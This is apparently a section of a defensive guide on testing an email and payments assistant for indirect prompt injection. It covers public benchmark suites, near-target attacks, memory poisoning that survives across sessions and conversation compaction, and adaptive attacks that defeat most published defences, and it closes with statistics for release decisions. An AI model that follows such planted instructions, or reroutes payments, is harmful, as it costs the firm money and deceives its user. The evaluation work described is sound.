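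Code should score the result by checking what the assistant did, such as which drafts exist after the run. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this method because an injection that fools the agent could also fool a model used as a judge. Answers without actions are harder to score, but the firm can search them for the planted number and have people check a sample.

Finally, the firm has to measure how often the assistant completes Maria's ordinary tasks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the authorizer Progent on open-ended tasks. Attacks rarely succeeded, but the agents completed fewer than 7% of the tasks even without an attack. Without Progent, the two models tested completed 46.7% and 36.7%.

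### What a test of the final prompt misses

The quickest test is to paste a malicious email into the answering model's prompt and see how the model responds. This tests only the last step, so it can overstate the risk if the retriever would never have selected the email. It can also understate the risk, because a reranker can move planted text up the list, as the end-to-end retrieval tests showed.

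Testing only a handwritten final prompt also leaves out every other model that reads the email. Text planted in the email can change a rewritten search query, or enter a summary that the software later labels as Maria's. The tester will probably label the email correctly in the handwritten prompt, so the test won't show whether the real pipeline does.

Stopping a test too early causes a similar error. In an example from Fei and colleagues, a user asks about March spending, and a planted transaction leads the agent to propose a payment to the attacker. Progent blocks the payment, and a test that ended there would count the defence as successful. But compaction then lists the blocked payment as unfinished work, and the next policy permits it. The test therefore has to continue past a compaction, which the tester can trigger by filling the conversation with harmless documents.

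### Testing across sessions

Testing memory takes at least two sessions. In the first, Maria asks for a summary of a mailbox that contains the planted email. The tester closes the session and waits until any background process that writes notes has finished. In the second session, Maria asks to pay the supplier named in the email, and the tester counts any forbidden outcome.

The tester should run the second session once with the email still in the mailbox and once after deleting it from the mailbox and the index. If the false account number still appears after deletion, it must have come from a note or some other copy. A third session, with a request unrelated to the supplier, shows whether the note affects other work.

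The software has to restore the notes to the same starting state between cases, or one case will contaminate the next. That state should include realistic genuine notes, because planted notes can look more influential in an empty store than they would be in use. Some cases should also run several ordinary sessions between the planting of a note and the payment, since each update of the notes can drop a source or combine two claims.

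### What the public suites measure

Public suites can help a firm choose a model or a defence before it tests its own system. *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) introduced BIPIA, an early suite for testing indirect injection. More capable models were more vulnerable to its attacks at the time. BIPIA gives the model prepared text and checks the answer, so it suits systems that only answer questions.

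The measured attack success rate depends partly on the judge. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) used a model as the judge, which counted any influence from the planted text as a success and usually counted unclear cases as successes too. A stricter judge would give a lower rate for the same answers.

AgentDojo gave the agent tools and a simulated world to act on. Its first version had 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases. Debenedetti and colleagues reported how often agents completed tasks without an attack, how often they completed them correctly under attack, and how often attacks achieved their aim. The best agents of 2024 completed less than 66% of the tasks without an attack, and attacks succeeded against them less than 25% of the time. Inspect Evals packages a version of AgentDojo that the US AI Safety Institute extended for a joint exercise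 with its UK counterpart.

Later suites use more realistic tasks or attacks. Agent Security Bench (2025) covers ten kinds of application. WASP tests agents that browse simulated Reddit and GitLab sites. DTap (2026) imitates widely used products, including PayPal and Google Workspace, in more than fifty environments. *Heads of Security* (2026) also uses a test in which an assistant summarises retrieved emails under an attack designed to make it write to the attacker. This is close to Maria's situation, but the test measures only whether the attack succeeds, so the firm would have to measure ordinary task success separately.

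| Suite | What the system does | How the suite detects success | Planted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA (2023) | Answers questions about emails, web pages, tables and code, and writes summaries | From the answer | Fixed |
| AgentDojo (2024) | Uses tools for banking, travel, team chat and office work | From the state of the simulated accounts | Fixed, but testers can add their own |
| AgentDyn (2026) | Handles open-ended shopping, coding and everyday tasks, some with useful instructions in documents | From the simulated environment | Fixed |
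| AutoDojo (2026) | Does tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn | As in those suites | Rewritten for each agent and defence |
| NTBench (2026) | Does text tasks from ten datasets, and tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn | From a judge or an exact match with a tool call | Fixed, with aims close to the user's task |

A model can learn to resist the older attacks by rejecting planted text that obviously abandons the user's task, such as a request to change a password when the user wants to pay a bill. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) introduces NTBench, which instead plants instructions for near-target outcomes. These resemble the correct result but contain an error or do harm. In one banking task, the user wants a recurring payment of 50, and the planted text asks for 51 to the same recipient.

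The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. The near-target columns cover incorrect outcomes, and Gong and colleagues tested harmful ones separately.

| Model | Text tasks, fixed aims | Text tasks, near-target | AgentDojo, fixed aims | AgentDojo, near-target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 1.5% | 10.9% |
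| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 1.5% | 16.4% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 1.6% | 21.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 4.4% | 27.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 5.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 2.3% | 32.4% |

These models differ clearly on the near-target aims but barely on AgentDojo's fixed aims. On text tasks, only DeepSeek stands out on the fixed aims, so a suite like BIPIA would probably also reveal little about the others. AgentDojo's tasks are still useful with different planted text, as the earlier role-spoofing results showed.

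There are some reasons to be cautious about the near-target rates. The model that wrote the planted text had seen a correct answer, which a stranger emailing Maria would not have seen. Many of the errors were minor, such as a payment scheduled one day late. For tool calls, the near-target test counted a matching call as a success, while the fixed test required a change in the simulated accounts. However, Gong and colleagues excluded errors that the model also made without the planted text, and their judge agreed with human reviewers on 91% to 93% of the text results checked.

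Near-target cases matter for the accounts assistant because they can pass the firm's other checks. For example, the firm's label policy would accept a slightly higher amount if the text stating it were planted in Harlow Paper's own invoice.

Public competitions also still reveal differences in how vulnerable models are. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced many of these, and the organisers plan quarterly updates because fixed benchmarks go out of date.

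### When the attacker adapts

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested each of 12 published defences with attacks adapted to it. Most had originally reported success rates near zero, and the adaptive attacks exceeded 90% against most of them. The defences were of four kinds:

- Prompt measures. Against delimiters and repetition of the task, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time and adaptive ones more than 95%.
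- Training. The rate for Meta-SecAlign rose from 2% to 96%, and an adaptive attack on StruQ succeeded in every case tested.
- Classifiers. The rate exceeded 90% for three detectors and reached 71% for the fourth, PIGuard.
- Secret checks, which depend on something the attacker doesn't know. One of them, MELON, runs the model a second time with a different request and compares the tool calls. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with it.

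The researchers warn against ranking the defences by these figures, because the tests differed. Some of the defences were also meant mainly to stop jailbreaks. None limits in code what the agent can do, as CaMeL does, so the results provide little evidence about designs of that kind.

A fair objection is that few real attackers have these advantages. The researchers assumed plentiful computing power and, for the classifiers, gave the attack the detector's confidence scores. A stranger who emails Maria's firm can't see those scores or send thousands of versions unnoticed. The researchers answer that they were testing whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break, and that security testing normally assumes the attacker knows the design.

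AutoDojo tests a weaker attacker, who doesn't know which defence is in use, learns only whether an attempt worked, and gets six rounds of revision. On GPT-4o-mini, an older model, this attacker still succeeded against PIGuard 28.0% of the time, compared with zero for AgentDojo's standard attack. Against DataFilter, a model that removes injected instructions from tool outputs, the success rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. Defences that limit the agent's actions did better. Against DRIFT, which plans the permitted calls from the user's request, the success rate rose only from 2.6% to 6.4%.

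When Ma and colleagues also gave this attacker the reasons for each failure and PIGuard's scores, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, because the revised text passed the filter more easily but steered the agent less well. Keeping the choice of classifier secret is therefore weak protection. The firm has one advantage over the tested system, because a fraudster gets no signal when Maria rejects a draft. But if the assistant is a commercial product, the fraudster can practise on another copy.

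Attacks also succeeded more often when the user's request left more to a document. With PIGuard, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user specified everything and 54.2% when the user told the agent to follow whatever instructions a document contained. The second figure comes from only 24 cases in four tasks, but most of the other suites showed a similar pattern. The firm's test should therefore include requests in which Maria gives the payee, account and amount, requests that leave the amount to an invoice, and requests to carry out whatever instructions are in an email.

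AutoDojo leaves out AgentDojo's office suite, the part closest to a shared mailbox. In a preliminary test, agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of the suite's cases, apparently because the documents were so long. A low attack success rate there would have reflected the agents' inability to do the tasks rather than any separation of instructions from retrieved text.

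### How much a run of failures proves

Even a test without a single successful attack leaves some risk. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. The chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is only 5%, so for 40 attempts

(1 − *p*)⁴⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072

A defence that stops all 40 attacks, as the gate for compacted conversations did, could still fail about 7% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this possible failure rate, here 7.5%.

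Repeated attempts matter even at much lower success rates than in the shopping tests. At 1% per independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The table combines the two calculations. The last column assumes that the true rate equals the upper bound.

| Attacked runs, none successful | 95% upper bound for one attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
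|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

Both calculations assume independent attempts. If the 40 runs consist of ten emails tested four times each, they may be little more informative than ten runs, for which the bound is 26%. The firm would learn more from testing 40 different emails than from repeating a few.

Dependence between attempts can also make repetition less dangerous than the formula suggests. According to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, a second-hand account, repeating attacks raised the institute's average success rate from 57% to 80%. If attempts were independent, two at 57% would have reached 82%, so some attacks probably failed nearly every time.

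An average success rate can understate what attackers achieve by trying repeatedly. In the competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), about 3.4% of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, yet participants got every model to commit every kind of violation they targeted. In a subset of the attacks, one query succeeded for 20% to 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model, and ten queries succeeded for nearly all of them on most models. These figures combine direct and indirect injection.

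The bound covers only attacks like those in the test. Three thousand failed attacks using one fixed text are almost no evidence that an email someone writes next month to get past the firm's classifier will also fail.

### Reading a release decision

Suppose Maria's firm tests its assistant with the defences from the previous sections. Before testing, the firm decides to release the assistant only if no run produces a forbidden outcome and the assistant completes at least 90% of ordinary tasks. The results below are invented. Each row covers 300 runs with different documents and wording.

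| Test | Planted text reached a model | Model proposed the forbidden action | Forbidden outcome occurred | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An email asks for a payment while Maria asks a question | 231 | 14 | 0 | 1.0% |
| An email gives a false account number, and Maria asks to pay the supplier | 262 | 38 | 0 | 1.0% |
| The same kind of email, but Maria asks to pay in a later session | 247 | 9 | 4 | 3.0% |
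| Text in an invoice asks for a slightly different amount or date | 300 | 11 | 11 | 6.0% |
| An email asks for private data in a reply or link | 219 | 6 | 0 | 1.0% |

With the defences, the assistant completed 279 of 300 ordinary tasks (93%) when there was no planted text and 270 (90%) when there was. Without the defences, it completed 285 (95%) when there was no planted text. The loss of usefulness is acceptable, but the assistant fails the security condition and shouldn't go into use as tested.

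In the first row, the model proposed 14 payments that Maria hadn't requested, and the authorizer blocked them all. Without the authorizer, about one email in 21 would have produced a draft. The firm can release this function only because the code checks every call the same way, however the email is worded. An upper bound of 1% from the test alone would be too weak for payments. The same reasoning applies to the second and fifth rows.

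The four failures in the later-session test involved suppliers missing from the register. The log shows that each email gave the account number in an unusual format, and the code meant to keep bank details out of the notes missed it. The note attributed the number to Maria, and the payment policy then accepted it as coming from her. The firm should turn off session notes until it has fixed both the number check and the attribution.

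In the fourth row, 3 of the 11 wrong drafts also appeared without the planted text, so the attack accounts for the other 8. All 11 would still have cost the firm money or caused a late payment. Code can compare the amount and date with the purchase order and the agreed payment terms, and flag any difference for Maria to review.

The firm could therefore release a narrower version, with the new comparison and without session notes, once it passes the test. The firm should rerun every row, because a repair for one path can open another. It should also use new documents, because the developers will have fitted the repairs to the old failures. Before turning the notes back on, it should repeat the tests across sessions.
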